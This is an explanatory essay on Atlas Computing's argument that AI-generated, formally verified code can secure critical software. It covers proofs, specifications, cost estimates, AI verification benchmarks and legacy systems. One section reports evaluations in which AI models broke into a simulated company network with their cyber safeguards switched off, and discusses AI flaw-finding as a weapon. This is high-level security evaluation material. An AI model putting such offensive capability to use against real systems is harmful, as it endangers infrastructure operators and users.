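# Atlas Computing's case for securing critical software with AI-generated verified code

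## Atlas Computing and the idea of verified software

Atlas Computing is a small American nonprofit that promotes the use of AI to produce formally verified software, meaning programs with a mathematical proof that they meet their specification. It argues that AI can make such proofs cheap enough to protect critical infrastructure, and that building such tools would also lower the risks from AI itself. Formal verification is decades old and has worked well in the few places where engineers have used it, but it remains rare because it takes a great deal of skilled labour. Much of Atlas's argument therefore depends on whether AI can reduce that labour.

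Atlas Computing formed in October 2023 and announced itself in April 2024 on LessWrong, a forum with a long-running interest in AI risk. By then it had raised nearly $1 million, mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival, and Protocol Labs, a developer of decentralised internet technology. It had two staff and no office. Evan Miyazono, co-founder and chief executive, has a doctorate in applied physics from Caltech and had led research at Protocol Labs, according to *Evan Miyazono*, a profile by Schmidt Sciences, a later funder. Daniel Windham, who ran the software side, had co-led software development for STITCHES, a set of tools, funded by the US military's research agency DARPA, for connecting separate systems (Schmidt Sciences, *Daniel Windham*). The two planned to build prototypes around Safeguarded AI, a research programme at the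 British agency ARIA.

In *Atlas Computing updates* (February 2024), Miyazono told supporters that he had drafted a two-page paper on formal verification for policymakers. That paper, Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification*, is the most compact version of the argument.

### Code, specification and proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification for every possible input. Atlas Computing says this requires the software, a specification of its goals and constraints, and a proof that the software meets the specification.

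Take a server that keeps a short message in a buffer, a block of memory 16 bytes long. A client may ask for the first *n* bytes of the message. In the programming language C, somebody might write:

```c
void reply(const char *buf, size_t len, size_t n, char *out)
{
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        out[i] = buf[i];
}
```

Here `buf` is the message, `len` is its length, `n` is the number of bytes the client wants and `out` is the reply. The function never uses `len`. If a client asks for 64 bytes, the loop copies the 16 bytes of the message and then the next 48 bytes in memory, which could include a password or an encryption key. Nothing in C prevents this. Heartbleed, a flaw researchers found in the cryptographic library OpenSSL in 2014, was the same kind of mistake. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, attribute it to a missing bounds check, which let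 attackers extract secret keys without leaving a trace.

The specification can be a single line: the number of bytes returned never exceeds the length of the buffer. In symbols, for all *n* and *len*,

returned(*n*, *len*) ≤ *len*.

The faulty function returns *n* bytes, so a proof would have to show that *n* ≤ *len* for every request. This fails when, for example, *n* = 64 and *len* = 16. If the programmer makes the loop stop at the smaller of *n* and *len*, the function returns *n* bytes when *n* ≤ *len* and *len* bytes when *n* > *len*. Neither result exceeds *len*, and these cases cover every request, so the property always holds.

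Testing gives a weaker result. A tester who asks the faulty version for 1, 8 and 16 bytes gets a correct reply each time. Testing every input is impractical even for this small example, because if *n* and *len* are 16-bit numbers, there are more than four billion combinations. As Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) note in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems (Extended Version)*, no number of passing tests shows that a program is correct, though one failing test shows that it isn't. When a verification tool fails to find a proof, the program may still be correct, because no tool can settle the correctness of every program in finite time. Engineers then adjust the program, the specification or the proof and try again, usually many times.

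The proof for a large program is far too long to check by eye, so many projects use a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Coq or Lean, which checks every step by computer. A reader then has to trust the checker and the specification, but not the person who wrote the proof.

Our one-line specification is weak because a function that always returned nothing would satisfy it. In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), Gernot Heiser, an operating-systems researcher who blogs as microkerneldude, uses a function that sorts a list of whole numbers to show how fast a complete specification grows. If the specification requires only a list of the same length in ascending order, a function that ignored its input and returned 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. If it also requires every returned number to occur in the input, [0, 0, 1] would still pass as the sorted form of [1, 0, 1]. A full specification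 must also say that each number occurs equally often in both lists. The same sorting code can satisfy all three specifications, but each stronger one needs a longer proof. Heiser cites a 2015 finding by Matichuk and colleagues that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the formal statement, at least for proofs that people write by hand in a proof assistant.

### The record before AI

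Atlas cites a handful of earlier projects as evidence that the method works. The best known is seL4, a microkernel, which is the core of an operating system that has to run with full privileges. A flaw there can expose everything that runs on top of it. In July 2009, a team at the Australian research institute NICTA finished proving that seL4's C code matches its specification. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that student projects and a port to another type of processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before verification began in earnest. Verification exposed another 144. These were mainly typos, misreadings of the specification and failures to update the code after the specification changed, but such simple slips were often enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole.

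CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Xavier Leroy, at the French institute INRIA, proved that its output behaves as the source code prescribes. A team that stress-tested C compilers with random programs later found 325 bugs in them. Fisher and colleagues report that CompCert's bugs were in an unverified front end and in its model of the hardware. In six processor-years of testing, the team found no errors in CompCert's middle stages, although it had found such errors in every other compiler. Atlas's third example, HACL\*, is a library of cryptographic routines. Huang and colleagues report that it has 31,000 lines, took less than one person-year of effort, and was proved with an automatic solver.

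HACMS, a DARPA programme, went further and had professional attackers try to break into verified software on real vehicles. At the start, the attackers had six weeks with the documents and source code. They made a quadcopter ignore its operator in flight, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. The researchers then rewrote much of the software in languages that rule out memory errors, and proved that the quadcopter would drop any malformed or unauthenticated message. After 16 months the attackers got another six weeks, again with all the source code, and failed to break in.

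In the next, harder round, the researchers used seL4 to isolate the flight-critical software from an ordinary Linux system that ran a camera application. They did much the same on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough for two pilots. They gave the attackers administrator rights inside the Linux part. The attackers wrecked the camera application but could not escape their partition or disturb the flight. Only some of the software on board was verified, and the kernel isolated the rest.

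Atlas Computing overstates these tests when it describes the HACMS attackers as having "physical access". Fisher and colleagues say the threat model excluded physical access because the programme focused on remote attacks that could hit many vehicles at once. In a last-phase demonstration that came closer to Atlas's description, neither malware loaded by a disloyal maintenance worker nor malware already on a camera module could make the helicopter leave its permitted area.

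### Why it stayed rare

Despite results like these, verified software is not widespread. Huang and colleagues searched for verified systems in actual use, found 65 candidates and included 32 in their final table, among them railway, aviation and nuclear software. One reason is a shortage of experts. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide. In early 2024, contacts at Amazon's cloud business, DARPA and the National Security Agency told Miyazono that they liked the idea of using AI to scale up verification, and the main limit sounded like a lack of talent.

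Other obstacles come from the work itself. Verified programs tend to run somewhat slower, since every shortcut that speeds up a program needs its own proof. They also reach the market later, often with fewer features. Verifying an existing program is harder than writing a program and its proof together, because the verifiers must first work out the intended behaviour from old code and documents.

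Atlas Computing writes that verified code in one project cost an estimated "roughly twice" as much as a comparable unverified system. It doesn't name the project, and its footnote leads only to a video. The figure most likely comes from the seL4 kernel, since Klein and colleagues give the same ratio. Writing the kernel took them 2.2 person-years. Specifying it and proving it correct took 20.5, of which 9 went into general tools and proof libraries that later projects could reuse. They estimated that a team doing the same for a new kernel would need 8 person-years. An ordinary kernel of that size would take 4, according to SLOCCount, a program that estimates development effort from the number of lines of code.

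So "twice" is one estimate divided by another. The same paper supports several other ratios:

| Verified system | Unverified system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat of seL4, estimated: 8 person-years | Ordinary kernel, SLOCCount estimate: 4 | 2 |
| Repeat of seL4, estimated: 8 | Pistachio, an earlier unverified kernel, as its developers reported: about 6 | 1.3 |
| seL4 without the general tools: 13.7 | Writing seL4 with no proof: 2.2 | 6 |
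| seL4 with the general tools: 22.7 | Writing seL4 with no proof: 2.2 | 10 |

A 2012 article had put the ratio at 25. One of the NICTA researchers, who signed as Toby (2015) on the project's mailing list, suspected that this figure was based on an early total of around 25 person-years, and recommended the 2014 paper as the authoritative source. Heiser's *Security is no excuse for poor performance!* (2022) gives costs per line of $400 for seL4, $100–150 for Pistachio, and $1,000 for a kernel that met high security standards by conventional means. By these figures, verification was already cheaper than the conventional way of meeting high security standards, though few buyers need software of that grade.

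The "twice" figure assumes that the tools exist and that the team knows how to use them. It covers only the proof that the code matches its specification. Further proofs that seL4 keeps data confidential and protects it from tampering took another 4.1 person-years. The figure also leaves out upkeep. Small optimisations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify, and one redesign of the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which task runs next, took nine person-months of proof work. By 2021 the proofs had passed a million lines, after more than 15 years of development and maintenance, according to HCSS's *Proof Robustness in the seL4 Verification* (2021), the abstract of a conference talk. The figures for unverified kernels, in turn, leave out the years of bug-hunting that follow release.

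The ratio is also a poor guide to larger systems. If proofs grow with the square of the specification, a specification ten times as long could need a hundred times as much proof, unless the program's designers can split it into parts and verify each separately. Nobody had managed to do that with seL4, where nearly everything is connected to everything else.

Researchers were trying to bring the cost down well before AI could help. Heiser's group designed a language called Cogent, which produces C code and a proof that the C is faithful to the original program. His blog post *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) reports that two file system functions took 0.6 person-years of effort per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. The functions totalled only 500 lines, and he warned against reading too much into the numbers. But he was confident that within a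 few years verified software would cost no more than ordinary software.

### Atlas's argument in four premises

Atlas expects AI to close that gap. Its theory of change (how its work is supposed to lead to the outcome it wants) has four premises, all in the two-page paper.

1. Critical software is vulnerable, and AI makes attacks easier. Atlas has in mind everything from power plants and cars to pacemakers and routers. AI lowers the skill that an attacker needs. If AI tools learn to patch flaws and exploit them at the same time, attackers gain, because patches take time to deploy. Atlas also cites a 2022 study in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one.

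2. Formal verification removes whole classes of flaw, because a proof covers every possible input, including those that no tester has tried.

3. AI can make verification cheap, and bring it into wide use in "years not decades". Atlas wants tools that draft specifications from ordinary language, help people compare them and find gaps, write programs to match, and supply the proofs. If a component that a program relies on changed, engineers could generate a new version of the program from the old specification.

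4. Wide use of verified software would favour defenders over attackers, and it would reduce the risks from AI. Atlas hopes that once developers find it cheap and easy to get AI outputs with checkable guarantees, research effort will move towards systems of that kind and away from risky general capabilities.

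## Making verified code cheap: from writing proofs to writing specifications

By mid-2026, AI agents could solve more than 90% of the problems in several verification benchmarks when given a specification. These results largely support Atlas's premise that AI will make verification cheap. But a proof is only as useful as its specification, and people still have to make the important decisions in writing specifications.

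### From a request to a checked proof

Atlas Computing's two-page paper describes a workflow that starts with a drafted specification and ends with a program and its proof. Atlas's April 2024 announcement adds that AI could also draft a specification from old code, that people would question the specification with the help of conventional software, and that a simple checker with no AI would examine the finished proof.

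Suppose a developer asks for a function that returns the first *n* bytes of a message, as in the Heartbleed example. AI can turn the request into a formal statement almost immediately. But the request doesn't specify what should happen when a client asks for 64 bytes of a 16-byte message. The server could send 16 bytes, send nothing or report an error. None of these options leaks memory, so the developer has to choose among them.

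Starting from old code is riskier. Given only the faulty C function, an AI could reasonably infer that it should return *n* bytes whatever the length of the message, and write that flaw into the specification as a requirement. To avoid this, somebody has to know which behaviour of the old program is deliberate.

Software can make these choices easier to see by translating the formal statement back into plain English, or by showing what the specification allows for awkward inputs such as *n* = 17. In *Formally Scalable AI Oversight Through Specifications*, Miyazono wondered whether a tool could group and label the states a program can reach. A reviewer might then spot a group that shouldn't exist.

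Once the specification is settled, people have much less to do. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that an AI that writes nonsense along the way does little harm, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI has to try again. Tegmark (2025) writes in *Provably Safe AI* that the checker can be just 300 lines of Python. A person should still read the final theorem and its assumptions, since the AI may have proved something easier than what the developer wanted.

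### How cheap proofs have become

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, uses the word "vericoding" for the part of this workflow in which the AI writes both the program and the proof from a formal specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, collects 12,504 specifications in three languages. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus (an extension of Rust) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to an automatic solver, while Lean usually needs more of it spelled out, which probably explains some of the gap. Adding a description in ordinary language made no significant difference.

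Tegmark quoted these figures in November 2025 and expected them to improve soon. Six months later, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao 2026), a thesis Tegmark supervised, reported that GPT-5.4 had solved 95.0% of 423 Lean problems from the same benchmark. The improvement came mainly from letting the model work as an agent, searching Lean's mathematical library and revising its attempts, with up to 50 calls to the model per problem. When Yao repeated the original method with newer models, the closed American ones, run without extended reasoning, did about as well as before.

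Another of Tegmark's figures needs a correction. He said that success on an easier task, in which the AI only helps to prove an existing program correct, had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. According to another thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the 96% counts every problem that at least one model solved. The best single model reached about 89%. In *AxDafny* (2026), Breen, Letson and colleagues have since reached 92.7% on this task with one system, which uses the verifier's feedback to repair failed attempts.

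Most of these problems are short and self-contained, and Yao concludes that the field needs harder ones drawn from modern code. *Vero* (2026) moves toward this by testing whether agents can build and verify whole software repositories. It gives credit only for complete solutions, because easy specifications can inflate a partial score and a single missing proof may mean that the program breaks one of its requirements.

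The best evidence from production software comes from SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes the complete proofs that Microsoft released in 2026 for two SymCrypt algorithms, SHA-3 and ML-KEM. SHA-3 reduces data to a short fingerprint, and ML-KEM lets two parties agree on an encryption key in a way that should withstand quantum computers. Preview builds of Windows already use the verified code.

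Microsoft's engineers began with the public standard for each algorithm. AI agents helped translate it into Lean, keeping the same loops and updates so that a reviewer could compare the two line by line. The Lean version also runs as a program, so the engineers could run it on official test cases. A tool called Aeneas translated the Rust code into Lean, and agents helped write the proof that the code matches the standard.

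Take the number-theoretic transform, a step in ML-KEM that makes it faster to multiply polynomials. The Rust function changes an array of 256 numbers in place, and uses different instructions on different processors. The theorem is much simpler. If *a* is the array and poly(*a*) is the polynomial it represents, then for every valid *a*,

poly(ntt_code(*a*)) = ntt_spec(poly(*a*)).

The engineers still had to review the translation of the standard, the theorems and the models of special processor instructions, which the proofs assume are correct. They also wrote the Rust code themselves, so SymCrypt doesn't test the whole workflow. Microsoft writes that agents can greatly speed up work that used to take specialists months, but it gives no hours or costs, so we can't use SymCrypt to update the estimate that verified code costs twice as much as ordinary code.

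In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) automated more of the process. His agents studied three existing codebases, wrote specifications and proved more than 1,200 theorems with almost no human labour. They found real bugs in a drone autopilot, which is good evidence that the method is useful. The number of theorems is weaker evidence because the agents chose what to prove.

### Why mathematics is the easier case

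AI has also formalised mathematics on a large scale. Meta's *AutoformBot* (2026) used thousands of agents to turn 26 textbooks into 500,000 lines of Lean. In February 2026, the company Theorem, whose founder Jason Gross previously worked at Atlas, released a Lean translation of all 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on the logic behind program verification. With AI assistance, translating them from the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) took about two person-days of human work. Theorem estimates that it would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand, about 350 times as long.

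We shouldn't expect the same ratio for ordinary software. A textbook already contains the statements to be proved, and mathematicians broadly agree on what they mean. In Theorem's project, the statements were already in a formal language, so the task was to carry them over faithfully, and a computer could check the result. Cryptography is similar because a published standard sets out what each algorithm must do. Nobody has written an equivalent document for most business software, or for the control system of a particular water plant.

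### The specification becomes the bottleneck

Heiser's sorting example showed how easily a specification can let a useless program through. If it requires only that the output be in order, even an empty list passes. In symbols, the full condition is

sorted(*output*) ∧ permutation(*output*, *input*).

*CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the correctness condition for mergesort, a common sorting method. The condition doesn't limit running time, so a program could meet it by trying every possible arrangement until it found the right one, which for 20 items might mean trying 2.4 quintillion arrangements. Barrett and colleagues therefore state a second theorem, that mergesort needs at most *n*⌈log₂ *n*⌉ comparisons for a list of *n* items, or 100 comparisons for 20 items. This theorem depends on a programmer marking by hand which operations count, and they warn that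 someone could get it wrong.

Checking that a specification expresses what people want is called specification validation. Wayne, in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods*, calls finding the right specification one of the biggest challenges in the field. Experts make mistakes even with small problems. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a set of 161 problems for testing whether AI can write verified code in Lean. They found that 80 of the problems had arguably wrong specifications, all of which CLEVER's creators had accepted. Where the specification was sound, the best agent completed up to 96.2% of the problems.

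In CLEVER, bad specifications were a much bigger problem than missing proofs. The vericoding benchmark contains some of CLEVER's problems, so its Lean scores may include proofs of the wrong statement, or failures on statements that no program could satisfy.

AI can also help write specifications. The agents in the audit wrote arguably valid ones for up to 98.8% of CLEVER's problems, but these sometimes differed from the benchmark's version because the plain-language description had more than one reasonable meaning. A better model could point out the ambiguity more reliably, but somebody would still have to tell it which meaning the customer intended.

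### Is a specification just more code?

If a specification has to cover every case, writing it may amount to programming in another language, with the same chances to make mistakes. A commenter in *The Coming Need for Formal Specification* (2025), an online discussion among programmers, had written formal specifications professionally and objected that they are simpler than the code only for some problems. File systems are one such problem, because they do complicated things with disk blocks but users only need to store bytes and get the same bytes back. Specifications get harder to write when a program exposes more of its functions to the outside.

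The usual reply is that a specification describes the result and leaves out the method. Wayne writes in *Using Formal Methods* that a high-level specification can be orders of magnitude shorter than the code. He means specifications of a design, which leave a lot out, and he warns that the last few percent of correctness take the most work. Reviewers can also check a specification without reading the program, by running examples or proving things that ought to follow from it. Kleppmann accepts that specifications will become the main difficulty but argues that they are much quicker to write than proofs were by hand. For the seL4 kernel, researchers wrote 23 lines of proof for every line of C.

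A recent conversion of zlib, a widely used compression library, supports both sides. According to *AI is rewriting the world's software. Who checks the math?*, an AI agent rewrote it in Lean with little human guidance and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for any input under one gibibyte:

decompress(compress(*data*)) = *data*.

This specification is far shorter than any compression program. But two functions that copied their input would also satisfy it, without compressing anything. A fuller specification would have to cover the file format, and perhaps the size of the output.

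I think the objection is strong for programs with many features and no agreed description of what they should do. It is weaker for security, where some of the most valuable requirements are short and apply to almost every program. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* distinguishes a property, which must always or never be true, from a specification of what a system does. "Never read outside the buffer" is a property, and proving it would have prevented Heartbleed without a full specification of OpenSSL.

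### What Atlas built

Atlas first worked on the whole workflow, then gradually concentrated on specifications. In July 2024 Miyazono announced a report on AI tools for formal verification that Atlas had produced with Shaowei Lin of the Topos Institute, a mathematical research organisation. In *Safety by Shared Synthesis*, Lin (2024) summarised the report's case in much the same words as Atlas's two-page paper. He used "shared synthesis" to mean people building specifications, programs and proofs together.

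In *AI-assisted coding*, a talk on the same work, Lin also argued for building programs that are correct by construction rather than having a language model write them token by token. Much of the progress since then has come from a less elegant method. Breen and colleagues, for example, let a language model write the code and the proof, run the verifier and repair whatever fails.

In October 2024 Atlas chose its first prototype, InterAgent. In *Q4 kickoff update*, Miyazono (2024) wrote that InterAgent would test whether software developers could easily write and debug formal specifications with AI tools. It would start with Aeneas, the Rust translator that Microsoft later used for SymCrypt. Aeneas was a good choice, though Microsoft's account doesn't mention Atlas.

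A grant from Schmidt Sciences then paid for a "Specification IDE", a workspace for generating, reviewing and validating specifications. Atlas planned to start with written descriptions of cryptography. It hired Gross for the ten months of the grant, but by April 2025 he had left early to work on more ambitious projects in autoformalisation, the translation of ordinary language into formal language. Rademaker, a formal-methods researcher, and Lin joined the project part-time. Miyazono also said that Atlas would produce and validate the specifications, while the Beneficial AI Foundation, a nonprofit that works on verified software, would verify the code.

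Atlas has released little evidence of how well these tools work. On its home page, *Sourcing owners for neglected AI risks*, it writes that Gross's experiments suggested today's AI was good enough for "meaningful progress", but it gives no data. The textbook translation is a concrete result, but Gross's company, Theorem, published it after he had left Atlas, and it tested proofs more than the writing of new specifications. Miyazono mentioned neither InterAgent nor the Specification IDE in his February 2026 update. It is still unclear whether ordinary developers can write and debug specifications with AI. The SymCrypt proofs don't settle this, since specialists worked on them.

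Atlas has achieved more through its part in shared infrastructure. Alexandre Rademaker is a technical lead of CSLib, an open library meant to do for computer science what Lean's mathematical library has done for mathematics. Barrett and colleagues list him under Atlas in their paper, alongside researchers from Amazon, Google DeepMind and several universities. They want CSLib to supply standard definitions, verified algorithms and a language called Boole. Tools could translate code from languages such as Rust and C++ into Boole. CSLib should make specifications easier to write, because developers could reuse, for example, a definition of "sorted" that others have already checked. Much of this is still a plan. By May 2026, slides from CSLib (2026) listed Rademaker under the Getulio Vargas Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, with no mention of Atlas.

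Rademaker also started moving the proofs of s2n-bignum, Amazon's library of large-number arithmetic for cryptography, from the proof assistant HOL Light to Lean. Rademaker's *Bignum-Lean* sets out 12 phases, of which two were complete in spring 2026. The first verified a two-instruction program, and the second added a way to verify longer programs in pieces. Branches, memory access, loops and arithmetic on large numbers were still to come.

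## Would verified code secure critical infrastructure?

Even if proofs took no effort to produce, somebody would have to get verified code into systems that are already running, and attackers could still look for a way around it. The need for verified code is greater than when Atlas first made its case, because AI has become very good at breaking into networks.

### The threat since 2024

Atlas Computing forecast in 2024 that AI would help attackers because it would lower the skill they need and because patches take time to deploy. The part about skill has held up well. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’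 the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. In April, the best model had completed an easier network with a planted way in in only 3 of 10 attempts (AI Security Institute). Zero Energy had no planted route, and security experts had reviewed its design.

The test conditions favoured the attacker in several ways. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network had automated defences but no security team to respond to an attack. It also had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the attacker fewer ways in but less to navigate. A setup error gave the models more internal access than the institute intended, similar to that of an attacker with a foothold but no login credentials.

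So the result shows that a skilled attack can now be cheap. It doesn't show that attackers gain more from AI than defenders do, since nobody was defending. We also can't infer from the success rate how much verified code would have helped, because that depends on how many of the routes relied on flaws in code rather than bad settings or excessive permissions.

Defenders get some warning before new cyber abilities reach open models, whose safeguards are easy to remove. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports the institute's estimate that open models trail closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten. A company that updates its software every week can use that time to find and fix flaws, but a power plant that updates its controllers once a year may not be able to.

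### Finding flaws or proving their absence

A common proposal for defending software with AI pairs one system that finds flaws with another that fixes them. Atlas objects that attackers could use the flaw-finding system as a powerful weapon. It argues that verification would let engineers prove the updated software correct without knowing what was wrong with the old version.

In the Heartbleed example, a flaw-finding tool might report a request that leaks memory. The defender can use that report to fix the server, but an attacker can use it to steal a password. An engineer who writes a new function and proves that it never reads past the buffer doesn't need to find the bad request.

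A proof also covers flaws that a search would miss. Suppose, for illustration, that a program has 20 flaws and a tool has an independent 90% chance of finding each one. The chance that it finds them all is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An attacker needs only one of the remaining flaws, although those are probably the hardest to find.

But verification can also help attackers, because a failed proof may reveal a flaw. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that Google DeepMind used to verify part of the code behind the messaging app Signal. To test the system, the researchers put two old bugs back into the code. In both cases the agents proved that the code was insecure, according to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (VPNLab.io, 2026). An attacker could run a similar system on public code whose flaws nobody has fixed. Sometimes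 writing the specification is enough to reveal a flaw. Engineers at the verification firm Runtime Verification found a parsing bug that way in the Linux code that isolates containers, separate compartments for running programs.

Atlas's worry about building a weapon is also less persuasive now, because the weapon already exists. GPT-6.2 Astra is a general-purpose model, and choosing verification over flaw-finding won't take it away from attackers. Flaw-finding also helps defenders. In a two-week exercise, staff at the AI Security Institute used frontier models to search a copy of their own research platform for flaws. They found and fixed a misconfiguration that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats*, an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre describes government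 teams uncovering flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to find.

The better argument for verification is that verified code needs fewer emergency updates. A patch or a verified rewrite protects a system only once the operator installs it. When flaws are found and fixed one at a time, that delay recurs for every flaw. Each patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. A verified rewrite removes a whole class of flaws in one rollout, and comparing versions reveals less when all the code is new.

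Patches can also be incomplete. While rewriting a Linux webcam parser, Runtime Verification found an overflow bug that somebody else had reported ten days earlier. Its engineers withdrew their own patch and reviewed the other one, which left one route to the error open. A proof that covered every input would have exposed that route.

### Legacy code

New software is easier to verify, but much of the software that runs critical infrastructure is old C code. According to DARPA, the usual verification methods don't suit this code because they assume that engineers start from scratch, that a formal specification exists, and that developers know formal methods. Replacing one part of an old system is also risky, since the new code may not work safely with the rest.

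DARPA's V-SPELLS programme, now complete, aimed to let ordinary developers replace old software piece by piece with verified code. *V-SPELLS*, by the software research company Galois, describes the tools the company built for the programme. Taphos, guided by an expert in the field, maps the old program and picks out the parts to change. Walrus translates those parts from C into a simpler model, which engineers edit. Oxide turns the model back into C and checks memory safety at every step, including after the new part joins the old program. The final check matters because code written in a safe language can still fail when it runs alongside unsafe code.

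These tools make it safer to change a program, but they guarantee much less than full correctness. For example, a memory-safe controller could still open the wrong valve.

It is also hard to tell which old behaviour other systems depend on. Suppose an old client of our example server always waits for exactly the *n* bytes it requested. If it asks for 64 bytes of a 16-byte message and the corrected server sends only 16, the client hangs. The engineers could keep it working, without leaking anything, by adding 48 zeros to the reply. But this would violate the original specification, which said that the reply must never be longer than the message.

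A better specification would say that memory outside the message can't affect the reply. Let *m* and *m*′ be any two states of the server's memory that contain the same message. Then, for every *n*,

reply(*m*, *n*) = reply(*m*′, *n*).

The second specification allows the padded reply and still rules out the Heartbleed flaw. An AI could prove that code meets either specification, but somebody has to know about the old client to see why the second is better. In a water plant, the equivalent might be a sensor that has sent slightly malformed messages for 20 years. A verified program that rejects all malformed messages would be secure but would cut off the sensor.

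AI can now also verify old code without replacing it. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 existing open-source libraries, working on the compiled code that a processor runs. This goes well beyond the benchmarks and single algorithms of earlier work, and verifying existing code avoids the risk of breaking something during a rewrite. But if the old code has a flaw, somebody still has to fix it and distribute the new version.

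The Signal project went further and proved what the encryption achieves, such as keeping past messages secret if a key leaks later. The project took four weeks, and the agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof relies on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. Schneier (2026) notes in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* that experts reviewed every specification.

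Signal is still a favourable case, because cryptographers have studied its protocol for years and its security goals are well understood. The proof also covers only part of the library. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the researchers verified a small program that uses the library for one-to-one messaging. Google described the method as computationally demanding, and Chaudhuri said there was "a long distance to go" before it could cover all software.

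### A test on critical code

HighVoltage, a project by Galois and the AI company Math, Inc., more directly tests whether AI can verify code that infrastructure already relies on. A centre at RAND, an American research institute, conceived and funded it. The project targets about 1,200 lines of C in the Linux kernel that carry out the handshake for WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections. During the handshake, two computers confirm each other's identity and agree on encryption keys. Galois' *High Voltage* lists industrial control systems and private 5G networks among WireGuard's uses.

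Atlas's 2024 paper counted WireGuard among its examples of formally verified software. But the protocol proofs described in WireGuard's *Formal Verification* concern the design, so they don't rule out coding errors such as a missing bounds check. One of them also applies to a slightly altered version of the protocol, because the real one doesn't fit the standard model.

HighVoltage is meant to prove that the deployed code follows the protocol's specification and is memory safe. Galois is using established tools in Rocq, while Math, Inc. is attempting the same task in Lean with newer ones. They hope to cut the work from person-years to days or weeks.

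Galois counts either a finished proof or a detailed account of where the tools or the AI fell short as success. That is reasonable for a research project, but only a finished proof would support Atlas's claim. In August 2026, Galois's project page still described the verification as something the team "will attempt" and gave no result. The Signal proofs suggest that the task is feasible, since they also cover a handshake.

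Even a complete proof would leave the handshake surrounded by unverified code. Nearly all of the Linux kernel's millions of lines run with full privileges, so a flaw in an unrelated driver could let an attacker read WireGuard's keys from memory even if every theorem about those 1,200 lines held. HACMS dealt with this problem by using seL4 to isolate the critical software, but operators can't easily do the same with an ordinary Linux machine.

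### What a proof doesn't cover

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, points out in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving code meets its specification doesn't prove that the system will work in the real world. The system can still fail if the specification is wrong or if the world differs from the proof's model of it.

Hardware is one source of trouble. Some processors take longer to divide some numbers than others, so an attacker who times a program may learn something about a secret number it divides. Bhargavan, in *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, describes a flaw of this kind, KyberSlash, in several implementations of Kyber, the encryption scheme that became ML-KEM. The code could give the right answer every time and still leak the key. To rule this out, a specification has to cover time as well as output. For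 any public input *x* and any two secrets *s* and *s*′,

time(*x*, *s*) = time(*x*, *s*′).

Bhargavan and his colleagues found KyberSlash, a timing leak, while verifying their own code, so verification can help with such leaks. But he warns that checks on source code don't catch leaks that a compiler introduces. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library written by AI, avoids the compiler by using assembly language, and its developers prove that the code runs in constant time. That proof still depends on how well their model matches the physical chip. The Signal proofs don't cover timing or power leaks, key generation, group chats or the phone apps.

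Other attacks don't need a flaw in the code. If an attacker logs in with an engineer's stolen password, a verified access-control system will let the attacker in, as its specification requires. A proof about application code also wouldn't have caught the misconfiguration in the AI Security Institute's cloud or the setup error in its test network, both of which were human mistakes. An operator could verify some settings too, for example by proving that no route leads from the office network to the pump controls. But somebody would have to update the model of the network used in that proof each time a contractor plugged in a new device.

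Hatfield-Dodds mainly criticizes using formal verification to make AI safe. He argues that even a small language model is far too large for current tools to verify usefully. Some researchers propose to prove an AI's actions safe relative to a model of the world, but he thinks this only shifts the problem to showing that the model is accurate. One such proposal would require proof that what DNA synthesis machines make is harmless to people. He estimates that meeting that requirement would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

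He also rejects the idea that verified software could replace general AI. He argues that machine learning will still do some tasks better, and that a user can turn a harmless tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and then doing it.

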